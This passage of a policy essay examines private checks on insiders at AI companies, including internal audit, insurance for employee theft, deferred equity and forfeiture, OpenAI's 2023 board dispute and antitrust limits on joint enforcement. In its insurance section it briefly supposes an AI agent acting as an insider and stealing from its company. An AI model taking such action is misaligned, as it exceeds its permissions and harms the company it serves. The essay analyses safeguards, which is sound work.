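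Internal auditors have caught fraud by top executives before. At WorldCom, an American telecoms company, executives had staff record ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated its profits by billions of dollars. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, and her team found the false entries. The chief financial officer asked her to delay the audit, but she went to the board's audit committee, and the board dismissed him. He and the former chief executive later went to prison.

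Cooper succeeded because she could reach directors who were willing to act, and because the false entries were still in the books. An AI company could create both conditions. Anthropic, for instance, could let its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint and dismiss the head of internal audit, and it could store a second copy of the access logs where no executive could alter it.

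## Insurance contracts and claims as a check on insiders

Insurers have their own money at stake in how well a company controls its staff. If an insurer misses a weak control, it may have to pay for the theft that follows, while an auditor who misses one may lose a client. Before selling a policy, an insurer can send a questionnaire, inspect the company, require particular controls or charge more to companies without them. When the company makes a claim, the insurer can refuse to pay if the company lied or broke a condition. But an insurer has this incentive only for losses it covers, and standard policies exclude most of the losses that people fear from insiders at AI companies.

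### Fidelity bonds

The oldest insurance aimed at insiders is the *fidelity bond*, which pays an employer when an employee steals from it. According to the insurance trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (1996), the American Bankers Association saw substantial evidence that employee dishonesty cost more than all the other risks covered by a bank's bond combined.

Tokio Marine HCC's *Financial Institution Bond* (1986), a standard form for banks, pays only if the employee meant both to cause the loss and to gain money from it for themselves or someone else. It would not pay if an engineer published a secret out of principle, without meaning anyone to profit. According to the American Bar Association's *Handling Fidelity Bond Claims*, some insurers have changed the wording so that either intention is enough.

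The bond stops covering an employee as soon as any director or officer who isn't colluding with the employee learns that he or she has done something dishonest. The dishonesty may have happened years ago at another company, and it needn't be of a kind the bond covers. If a bank discovers that a cashier cheated on expenses in a previous job but keeps him anyway, and he then steals $5 million, the bank bears the whole loss.

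This clause gives an employer a strong reason to dismiss a known offender, and no court has to order the dismissal. It also gives managers a reason to avoid investigating employees, because cover continues until they learn of any dishonesty. Courts have disagreed about whether such a clause applies to dishonesty that the employer knew about before the policy began. Stein (2023), in *Termination Provision in Fidelity Insurance Policies Split In Authority*, advises companies to consider the risk of keeping a known offender as well as the policy's detailed terms.

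Other companies can buy similar cover in a crime policy. The *Commercial Crime Policy (Discovery Form)* (2005), which the Insurance Services Office wrote as standard wording for American insurers, requires a company to tell the police about most suspected crimes before it can claim, but makes an exception for theft by employees. A company can therefore recover its money without involving the police. The insurer then takes over the company's right to sue, so the employee still faces the threat of a civil suit.

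The terms are less useful against leaders. The bank bond counts officers as employees, so it covers theft by a salaried chief executive, but it excludes most of what directors do as directors. The crime policy excludes theft by the insured company itself, by its partners and by the owners of a limited liability company. Without this exclusion, owners could steal from their own business and claim the money back from the insurer.

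The crime policy also defines an ordinary employee as someone the company has the right to direct and control. If a founder holds enough votes to choose the board, an insurer could argue that nobody has that right over the founder. The insurer would then have no money at stake in whether the founder could bypass the company's controls.

### Why crime policies don't cover model weights

The ISO crime policy excludes stolen model weights in several ways. It does not pay for losses from the disclosure of trade secrets. Apart from money and securities, it covers only tangible property, which it defines to exclude computer programs and electronic data. It also defines theft as taking property "to the deprivation of the Insured", but a company still has its weights after an engineer copies them. ISO has since revised its crime forms, adding an exclusion in 2015, according to PropertyCasualty360's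 *Commercial Crime Coverage Form* (2015). Individual insurers can also write their own terms.

Insurers have long avoided covering the largest insider losses. The bank bond excludes losses from trading, even when an employee hid the trades in fictitious accounts, so a bank with this wording could not have claimed for a loss like the one Jérôme Kerviel caused. Both the bond and the crime policy also exclude losses from "usurped power", an old insurance term for an attempt to take over the government's authority by force. An insurer would therefore owe nothing under either one for the kind of breach Forethought fears most.

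The crime policy gives the insurer the right to inspect the company at any time, but the insurer doesn't have to. Any inspection is only for deciding whether to insure the company and what to charge. The policy states, "We do not make safety inspections."

### Whether insurance makes companies more careful

Suppose a company has a 3% chance each year of losing $10 million to a dishonest employee. Having a second person approve payments would cost $200,000 a year and reduce the chance to 0.5%. This would reduce the company's average loss by $250,000 a year, so it hires the approver. If an insurer covered the whole loss for a fixed premium, the company would save nothing by having an approver and would stop paying for one, a problem known as moral hazard.

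The insurer could solve the problem by charging $50,000 a year to companies with a second approver and $300,000 to companies without one. It could also make the company bear part of any loss, but the company's share would have to exceed $8 million before hiring the approver was worthwhile. The discount works better if the insurer can tell whether the approver checks anything.

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can often regulate safety better than the government can. Insurers collect detailed information about risk and compete for customers by finding cheap ways to reduce it. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps whatever it saves by preventing a loss. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they cite a hidden device that helps police trace stolen cars. Drivers buy too few of these devices on their own because some of the benefit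 goes to other car owners, whose cars are also less likely to be stolen. Insurers often give a 20% discount to drivers who have one.

Ben-Shahar and Logue also explain that insurers check questionnaires cheaply by accepting most answers as true, investigating only the customers who later make a claim, and canceling the policy if they find an important false answer. Cancellation could penalize management override. If an AI company stated on its questionnaire that nobody could access its weights alone, and a theft revealed that the chief executive could do so through an emergency account, an insurer that covered the theft could refuse to pay. But the company's shareholders would bear the cost, and the weights would already have been stolen.

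Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites several sceptics, including the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. They and others have described insurers who charged too little to win customers, or who encouraged box-ticking that protected companies from lawsuits without making anyone safer. Trout writes that the sceptics regard insurers' efforts as a "Band-Aid" for a problem that insurance created. On this view, the discount in the example above merely persuades the company to hire the approver it would have hired without insurance.

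Trout replies that insurers can do more than this when companies start out too careless. A fireproof house also protects the houses next door, and an insurer of the whole street gets the full benefit, while the owner gets only part of it. An insurer of every frontier AI company would likewise gain when the others copied a control that one company developed. It would also be less affected by race pressure than the companies. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers already punish companies for faulty products. Reputation seems to be the weakest check on harm to outsiders, so the argument deserves attention even though Trout works for an AI insurer.

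### Evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers data breaches and hacking, is the closest test of whether insurers can improve computer security. Talesh (2025), in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, studied the industry through interviews, observation and documents. Insurers offered their customers services to prevent and detect attacks, but Talesh concluded that these services largely reassured customers and the public without making the customers' data safer. Regulators and rating agencies nevertheless came to defer to insurers' practices.

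Schwarcz reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 study with Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar. They found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers may also have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransom payments.

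Trout thinks cyber insurers have improved recently. They used to rely on long annual questionnaires, but now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies. Insurers also agree on some basic requirements, such as multifactor authentication. He concedes that insurers have sometimes provided lawyers who stopped investigators from telling a hacked company what had gone wrong, because a written explanation could become evidence of negligence.

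Cyber insurers are good at making a profit, but that is little evidence that they prevent attacks, since an insurer can make money from careless companies by charging them enough. Trout reports that insurers paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected in 2017, even though two major attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck companies around the world that year.

Better evidence would come from comparing claims by companies with a particular control to claims by similar companies without it. CSIS notes that cyber insurers never pooled their incident data systematically, so outside researchers can't easily make this comparison. Figures from a single insurer or broker could be biased, because the publisher also sells the insurance. The controls that insurers most often require are also aimed mainly at outsiders. Multifactor authentication, for example, stops a hacker who has an engineer's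 password but not an engineer who misuses their own account.

### Nuclear insurers

Insurers have much more power in the nuclear industry, because American law does not let a company run a commercial reactor without liability insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 arranges this insurance in two layers. Private insurers pay first. If the damage exceeds their cover, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, much as Friedman proposes for AI companies. The act caps the industry's liability at the total of the two layers and leaves Congress to decide what to do about damage above the cap.

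American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, provides the liability cover. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a *mutual* (an insurer owned by its policyholders), covers some of the operators' other risks. According to Trout, nuclear insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and model possible accidents. Their criticism is hard to ignore because an operator can't easily switch insurers.

By the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report estimated one per 20,000 years. In a country with 100 reactors, that would mean an incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. Trout says the insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right, although they had very little data. This is good evidence that insurers with enough at stake can assess a new danger well.

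The evidence that insurers made the plants safer is weaker. Serious incidents have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but federal inspectors and the industry's own body were also examining the plants. The liability cap also limits what insurers can achieve, because neither they nor the operators would pay for damage above it.

### What AI companies can buy in 2026

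AI companies have no comparable duty to insure, and many insurers are withdrawing from AI. More than 60 American insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies. CSIS reports that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April 2026. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of a false accusation.

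The scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that this worry was overstated, since existing policies were already paying some AI claims and a specialised market would grow, as it did for cyber insurance. A few insurers have begun to offer specialised policies, but they usually cap coverage at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

The AI developers themselves need far more cover than that. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case and used its own money. An insurer has little influence over a company that can manage without it, and a $300 million policy would equal only 0.02% of Anthropic's market value at listing. Insurers have slightly more influence than this suggests, because business customers often require suppliers to carry ordinary liability and cyber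 insurance.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive can help a company set money aside for claims, but it is a poor check on the company's leaders. Inspectors who objected to the chief executive's access to the weights would be challenging the person who ultimately runs their employer.

No AI insurance policy now on sale appears to depend on how well a developer controls its insiders. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company comes closest to using insurance as regulation. It covers customers only if they meet its standard for AI agents, and outside testers check compliance every quarter. But a company could presumably pass while its chief executive kept sole access to the model weights. The insurer AXA XL covers companies against the poisoning of their own models' training data, one of the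 ways an insider might subvert a model. That gives it a reason to ask who can change the data, though CSIS mentions no such requirement.

AI agents that act as insiders create another gap in cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) crime policy defines an employee as a "natural person", so a company could not claim under its employee theft cover if an AI agent stole from it. Cyber policies that define a "user" as an employee or contractor may have a similar gap. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

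### Compulsory insurance and a federal backstop

Because AI companies can't buy enough cover and may not want it, several people have proposed making it compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, favours a requirement modelled on the one for nuclear power. Trout would require the major developers to insure against specific catastrophes and would not let them use captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. He would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. If they refused, the government could make insurers offer cover jointly, at a higher price.

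A July 2026 report by Trout's employer, several insurance firms and researchers from organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic outlines how the layers might work. Private cover would pay the first $500 million or so, and an industry-financed fund would pay the next few tens of billions. A government backstop would cover losses beyond that. CSIS recommends preparing such a backstop now but delaying its introduction until there is enough loss data to design it properly.

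CSIS warns that the nuclear model fits AI badly. The United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known locations, whereas one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This objection is weaker for insider breaches. A few companies hold the most valuable weights, so an insurer could inspect all of these companies much as nuclear insurers inspect reactors.

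Whether the insurer had a reason to do so would depend on the wording of the policy. Liability insurance pays when somebody successfully sues the company. If an engineer sold the weights to a foreign government that used them quietly, there might be no lawsuit and nothing for the insurer to pay. Even if the buyer later used the weights in an attack, a court might not hold the company responsible. The insurer might also invoke an exclusion for acts of war. The drug company Merck spent years fighting its insurers over such an exclusion after the NotPetya cyberattack, in a dispute worth about $1.4 billion. A compulsory policy would therefore need to name theft of weights as a covered event and pay a fixed sum when it happened. The money could go to a public fund, so that the company did not profit from its own carelessness.

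Insurers also need to know about past incidents. CSIS proposes an anonymous national database, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. It argues that AI incidents are safer to share than cyberattacks, because reporting that a chatbot invented a medical code doesn't help criminals. Insider theft is an exception, since a useful report would describe how the thief got past the controls. There are also so few frontier developers that readers might guess which one filed a report.

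If insurance were compulsory, an insurer could refuse to renew a company's policy until the chief executive gave up sole access to the weights. The company would have to stop work if it had no other cover. Few other private bodies would have so much power over a company's leaders, though the insurer's power would depend on the state requiring insurance. A mutual might hesitate to use this power. Trout points out that no single member would control its board, but if there were only a handful of members, their chief executives could agree not to ask one another for concessions none of them wanted to make.

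## Deferred equity and forfeiture terms for AI company staff

Instead of insuring against an insider's dishonesty, a company can put the insider's own money at stake by paying staff partly in shares that they receive over several years and lose if the company dismisses them. At the largest AI companies, these shares are now worth enough to compete with a bribe. They also give staff a reason to protect the share price and stay on good terms with the people who control the company, which makes staff less useful as witnesses.

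### Hostages and bonds

Klein and Leffler's firms gave customers a hostage by spending money that they could recover only by staying in business. Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) describes how two businesses can agree on a hostage. Suppose a supplier has to build machinery that only one buyer can use. If the buyer could cancel freely, the supplier would refuse the work or charge more for the risk. The buyer gets a better price if it hands over something it would forfeit by cancelling, so it has a selfish reason to offer the hostage.

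*Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of later research, notes that a hostage can also compensate the cheated party, and that offering one can signal trustworthiness. Shares serve neither purpose well at an AI company. Forfeited shares benefit the other shareholders, while the harm from a stolen model may fall on outsiders. And a spy would accept a long wait for his shares as readily as anyone else, since his real employer can make up the loss.

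Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied similar reasoning to police and other officials who might take bribes. Each official would post a bond on joining, receive the interest every year as extra salary, and get the bond back on retirement unless caught cheating. With a $1 million bond and a 10% interest rate, an honest official would receive an extra $100,000 a year and get the $1 million back at the end, so posting the bond would leave them no worse off. The scheme also deals with the final-period problem, because officials still have the whole bond to lose on their last day, whereas someone whose only stake is a well-paid job has almost nothing left to lose. By the earlier deterrence condition, if the chance of detection is 50% and officials keep the bribe even if caught, it takes a $40 million bond to deter a $20 million bribe.

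Few recruits could pay a bond like that. Edward Lazear's *Why Is There Mandatory Retirement?* (1979) showed how an employer can build one up gradually by paying people less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old. A worker caught shirking loses the well-paid years. The drawback is that older workers earn more than they produce and so want to stay indefinitely, which was Lazear's explanation for compulsory retirement ages.

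Lang argues in *Why Was there Mandatory Retirement?* that, under this theory, employers would never need to monitor staff to stop them shirking if bonds cost nothing to arrange. Employers do monitor, so Lang concludes that bonds must be costly. Deferred pay has not ended theft either. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, which Lang co-wrote, cites a 1988 review that conservatively estimated American businesses' losses from employee theft at $15 billion to $25 billion a year.

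### The risk that the employer keeps the bond

One drawback of deferred equity is that the employer holds the money and may find an excuse to keep it. For example, a company could save $2 million by dismissing an engineer on a pretext the month before she is due shares worth that amount. In Lazear's model, the employer's reputation restrains it, because a company known for such dismissals would have to pay new recruits up front. But a company that expects AI to replace most of its engineers within a few years has less reason to care what future engineers think of it.

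Williamson suggested choosing a hostage that the giver values and the holder does not. His example was a king who loves his two daughters equally and should send the plainer one as the hostage, since her captors will be less tempted to keep her. An AI company could similarly send forfeited shares to a charity and let an outsider decide when staff forfeit them, so that the company would gain nothing from a false accusation.

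California restricts cash bonds of the kind Becker and Stigler described. An employer can generally demand one only from someone it entrusts with property of equal value, and must keep the money in a bank account from which withdrawals need both sides' consent. These rules do not apply to unvested shares.

### How much staff have to lose

Shares *vest* when they become the employee's own. Suppose an engineer receives a grant worth $8 million that vests evenly over four years. After three years she owns $6 million in shares outright and has $2 million left to lose. A rising share price can make both amounts much larger.

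| Years worked | Unvested, constant share price | Unvested, share price doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8 million | $8 million |
| 1 | $6 million | $12 million |
| 2 | $4 million | $16 million |
| 3 | $2 million | $16 million |
| 4 | $0 | $0 |

In both cases the stake disappears on the last vesting date, so an employer that wants to preserve it has to keep making new grants. The temptation to steal a model may also grow with the stake, because a model that makes its developer worth eight times as much is probably also worth more to a thief.

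Vesting differs from Becker and Stigler's bond because an official who leaves honestly gets the bond back, while an engineer loses her unvested shares whether she resigns to look after a parent or gets caught copying model weights. Once she has decided to resign, the shares no longer give her any reason to behave. Vesting therefore mainly rewards people for staying, and it deters theft only among those who want to stay.

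AI company staff can have large amounts of equity to forfeit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that options and share units for Anthropic's staff covered about 2.8 billion shares when the company listed. About 1.03 billion of these were units whose holders had not yet worked long enough to earn them. At the listing price of $83, the unearned units were worth about $85 billion, or an average of $16 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. With a 50% chance of detection, the risk of losing $16 million would deter an engineer from taking a bribe of up to $8 million. Holdings vary widely, though, and a recent recruit with access to the weights may have far less to lose than an early employee who no longer writes code.

 

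Much of this value appeared within a year. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was planning to let staff sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, the figure it was also discussing with investors in a funding round. Nine months later the company listed at more than four times that valuation. The price can also fall quickly. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that the shares first traded at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $81.91 five days later.

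### Selling shares

A private company keeps some leverage over staff even after their shares vest, because they usually need its help to sell them. In 2024 OpenAI let SoftBank buy up to $1.6 billion of its shares, but only from people who had received their units more than two years earlier (Fortune, 2024). An employee who fell out with the company could fear missing the next sale.

Sales have since become much larger. More than 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion more (Calcalist, *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*). Someone who already has $30 million will worry less about losing $2 million of unvested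 shares. The employer can no longer take that $30 million, although a court could.

Staff don't always want to sell. In an April 2026 sale, Anthropic's employees offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy (TenderOffer.co, 2026, *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares*). This left more of their wealth tied to the company, but a listing makes it easier for them to sell later. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Insiders still had billions of shares that they could not yet sell (MarketWatch, 2026, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*), so the hold that these shares give the company over them will weaken in stages. OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, but by September its chief executive, Sam Altman,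 was saying that it would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

Competition for staff also makes the threat of losing equity a weaker deterrent. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped making new recruits work six months before any of their shares vested, and that xAI had made a similar change. This leaves a new recruit with slightly less to lose, but it also means the company can no longer keep the shares by dismissing someone in the fifth month. A rival can also compensate an engineer for whatever they forfeit by leaving, though it would be unlikely to do so for someone known to have stolen from their employer.

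### OpenAI's threat to vested equity

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign and said that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

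Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published 2023 company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity, including the power to bar them from share sales. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from their promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

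A threat to take back equity can silence people even if the company never carries it out, so Altman's statement that OpenAI had taken nothing back is weak reassurance. Because of the secrecy, an outsider who heard no complaints from former staff could not tell whether they had none or were keeping quiet to protect $5 million in equity. Nobody outside the company knows how many people the threat silenced.

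The episode also shows that reputation can restrain a company. OpenAI backed down in about a week without a court order, probably because it needed to keep recruiting. But it did so only after one person was willing to give up most of his wealth and a journalist obtained the documents.

### Staff against the board in November 2023

Six months earlier, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Dismissal is the strongest private sanction available against a chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

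At the time, staff expected to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion, and press reports said that Altman's dismissal had put the sale in doubt. An employee who expected to receive several million dollars had an obvious reason to want him back. Staff also had other reasons: many admired him, the board had explained very little, and the company looked likely to collapse. The letter alone doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

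The case shows that a board's formal power to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use if the staff will leave with him. Staff who hold shares are more likely to do so when they believe that the company's value depends on its leader. The case does not show that the board was right. A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety.

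Anthropic's arrangements give staff a formal role in such a dispute. Its outside trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven founders jointly hold a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and other employees receive a class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trustees. If directors elected by the trustees dismissed a founder for bypassing insider controls, they might therefore need the support of employees whose savings would fall with the share price.

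The same financial interest could discourage an employee from reporting misconduct. Suppose an engineer holds $20 million of shares and discovers that the company has exposed its customers' data. If the news reduced the share price by 2.31%, the average fall for British companies that wronged customers or investors, she would lose about $460,000 by reporting it. She would lose more if the board dismissed an executive whom investors considered irreplaceable.

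### What the law allows

Many AI companies have incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have become more willing to enforce forfeiture terms. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), former partners of a financial firm had agreed to lose deferred payments if they joined a competitor. A lower court refused to enforce the term because it found that the term restricted competition unreasonably. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the partners remained free to compete but had agreed to lose the payments if they did. In *LKQ v. Rutledge*, decided that December, the court extended this reasoning beyond partnerships to an ordinary company that sought to recover share proceeds from a manager who had left for a rival.

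An employer that cancels an employee's equity can also lose the ability to enforce the promises the employee made in exchange. In *North American Fire v. Doorly* (2025), a company dismissed an executive for cause and cancelled the units it had given him in return for promises not to compete or recruit its staff. Delaware's Court of Chancery held that the promises were unenforceable because the cancellation left him with nothing for them. That reasoning is open to dispute, since courts usually ask whether each side offered something when they signed. An employer could avoid the problem by also paying some cash that the employee would keep.

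California law is much less favorable to these terms, and many people with access to frontier models work there. The state has long treated most noncompete agreements as void, and in 1965 its Supreme Court refused to let a company cut off a former employee's pension for joining a rival. A law that took effect in 2024 extends the ban to agreements signed in other states. California also generally prevents employers from making California staff litigate in other states, unless the employee had a lawyer when negotiating the contract. A company therefore can't count on a Delaware court to decide the case.

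A company can still cancel the unvested shares of someone who steals. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of unvested shares by an employee who had resigned, because he had not earned them. Recovering vested shares is riskier. California forbids employers to take back wages they have paid, and an employee could argue that vested shares count as wages. The company might have to sue for damages instead, which would again mean relying on a court.

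Whistleblower laws limit what a company can ask in return for equity. A federal rule prohibits impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the commission about the company's agreements. California's SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Reports go to the company's officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

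These laws leave gaps in who and what they cover. SB 53's special protection applies to staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who notices the chief executive's emergency account may have to rely on more general laws. Those mostly protect people who report suspected illegality, and bypassing an internal control may not be illegal.

### Evidence from bankers' bonuses

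After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators made banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for several years. If misconduct came to light, the bank could cancel the unpaid part (*malus*) or demand repayment of money already paid (*clawback*).

The 2008 financial crisis gives little reason to think that owning shares is enough to make leaders careful. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found no evidence that banks did better when their chief executives' wealth was more closely tied to the share price, and some evidence that they did worse. The executives lost a great deal of money themselves, so they had probably not seen the danger coming. But in *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns had together already taken out about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales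 between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Novaknown reports that Anthropic's seven founders each sold about $280 million of shares at the listing, or nearly $2 billion in all.

In an experiment published by the Bank of England in 2021, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that bonuses proportional to profit encouraged people to take risks and that malus reduced this effect. Malus had less effect when participants had to hit a target to earn any bonus. It may therefore work less well at AI companies if a team believes that everything depends on releasing a model before a rival does.

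*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) presents a model in which compulsory deferral can also backfire. A bank that must defer a manager's pay can change the rest of the contract, which may weaken the manager's incentive to control risk. In the model, moderate deferral reliably helps only if the manager has good job options elsewhere, and very long deferral always does harm. AI researchers have excellent options elsewhere, so a moderate rule might work better for them than for most people.

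Wells Fargo provides an example of a large forfeiture. Under pressure to meet sales targets, its staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years. Its board eventually cancelled or recovered about $69 million in pay awarded to the former chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million awarded to Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. The board imposed these penalties only after regulators had fined the bank $185 million in September 2016, almost three years after the Los Angeles Times first described the sales pressure.

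Since 2023, American companies with listed shares, now including Anthropic, have also had to recover some executive bonuses after correcting false accounts, even if the executives were not to blame. The rule covers pay that depends on financial results. It would not apply to an executive who copied a model, or to shares that vest only with time.

### A bond that does not buy silence

An AI company could come closer to Becker and Stigler's design by holding back some vested shares for a few years after people leave. Anyone who committed no breach would get all of their shares, so the risk of losing them would still deter somebody who had already decided to resign. The contract would list the breaches that forfeit the shares, such as copying weights or disabling access logs, and would exempt criticism and reports to regulators. Staff would probably demand higher pay for the delay. A company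 that adopted the scheme alone might lose recruits, but an agreement among rivals on common terms would raise antitrust questions.

Such a bond would suit engineers better than chief executives. An outside arbitrator could compare an engineer's access records with the contract, but a chief executive may control those records and is likely to be much richer. At Anthropic, the directors whom the trustees elect could decide on a founder's forfeiture, unless the founders and staff overruled the trustees. Even after a forfeiture, each founder would keep the $280 million from the listing unless a court ordered them to repay it.

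## Antitrust law on joint enforcement by competing AI companies

Many private checks on insiders, such as refusing to hire a known thief or withholding employees' shares, work better when rival companies adopt them together. But American courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors. Companies may be able to adopt the milder measures jointly under antitrust law, but joint use of the measures that would hurt insiders most could be illegal.

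### Section 1 and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two main tests. Under the *per se rule*, a court condemns an agreement without asking why the parties made it. Judges reserve this rule for agreements that nearly always harm customers, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Under the *rule of reason*, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Most American cases fall under the rule of reason, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

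Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. If Google reads Anthropic's security policy and decides on its own to copy it, neither company has broken the law.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust cases. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and a conviction can carry a fine of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses, so a company can still face ruinous claims from its customers or staff even if federal officials have promised not to act against it.

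AI companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers made a similar argument when it banned its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies can still argue that an agreement helps competition, for instance because customers can compare companies more easily when all of them report against one security standard. Many insider controls also barely affect competition. For example, five companies that each require two people to approve access to model weights can still compete on price and quality.

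### Joint measures by level of risk

These ratings are inferences from cases about other industries.

| Joint measure | Antitrust risk | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low | Revealing prices, pay or release dates |
| Common security standard | Low | Writing it to shut out a rival |
| Common vetting standard | Fairly low | Agreeing whom to reject |
| Shared list of dismissed insiders | Medium | Agreeing not to hire anyone on it |
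| Expulsion from an industry body | Varies | Making membership essential to the business |
| Common deferred-pay terms | High | Fixing amounts or waiting periods |
| Verified pause | High | Binding promises and penalties |

### Incident reports and security standards

Courts usually assess exchanges of information under the rule of reason. A report on how an engineer got weights past a transfer limit helps other companies close the same gap and contains no pricing information. But if the report included the stolen model's name and planned launch date, rivals could time their own launches around it, so the company should leave both out.

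Courts are also fairly tolerant of technical standards, as long as the people who write them don't use them against a competitor. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring feared that a widely used fire-safety code would allow plastic pipe. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic pipe, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies.

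In *Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at the leading manufacturer of a boiler safety device sat on the committee that interpreted an engineering society's boiler code. He helped draft an inquiry to the society, and the reply implied that a new competitor's device was unsafe. The manufacturer's salesmen then showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though its volunteers had misused its name without its approval.

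A standard for protecting model weights could be used against competitors in the same way. Suppose the leading companies agreed that no responsible developer lets its weights leave its own machines. This would be a sensible control against theft, but it would also label as irresponsible every competitor that publishes its weights for anyone to download. To avoid the charge of targeting those competitors, a standards body could give them votes, publish its reasons and limit the rule to models that are meant to stay secret.

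### Lists of dismissed insiders

In the 1930s, 176 American dressmakers belonged to the Fashion Originators' Guild, which tried to stop shops from selling copies of its members' designs. The Guild sent shoppers to look for copies, held trials and fined members who broke its rules. It listed uncooperative shops on red cards and sent the cards to its members, who refused to supply those shops. In 1941 the Supreme Court described the Guild as "an extra-governmental agency" and ruled against the scheme. It added that the dressmakers could not have justified their boycott even if copying had been illegal in every state.

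An AI industry body with inspectors, a tribunal and a list of people nobody may hire would look a lot like the Guild. Such a body would not be safe from antitrust law just because stealing model weights is a crime.

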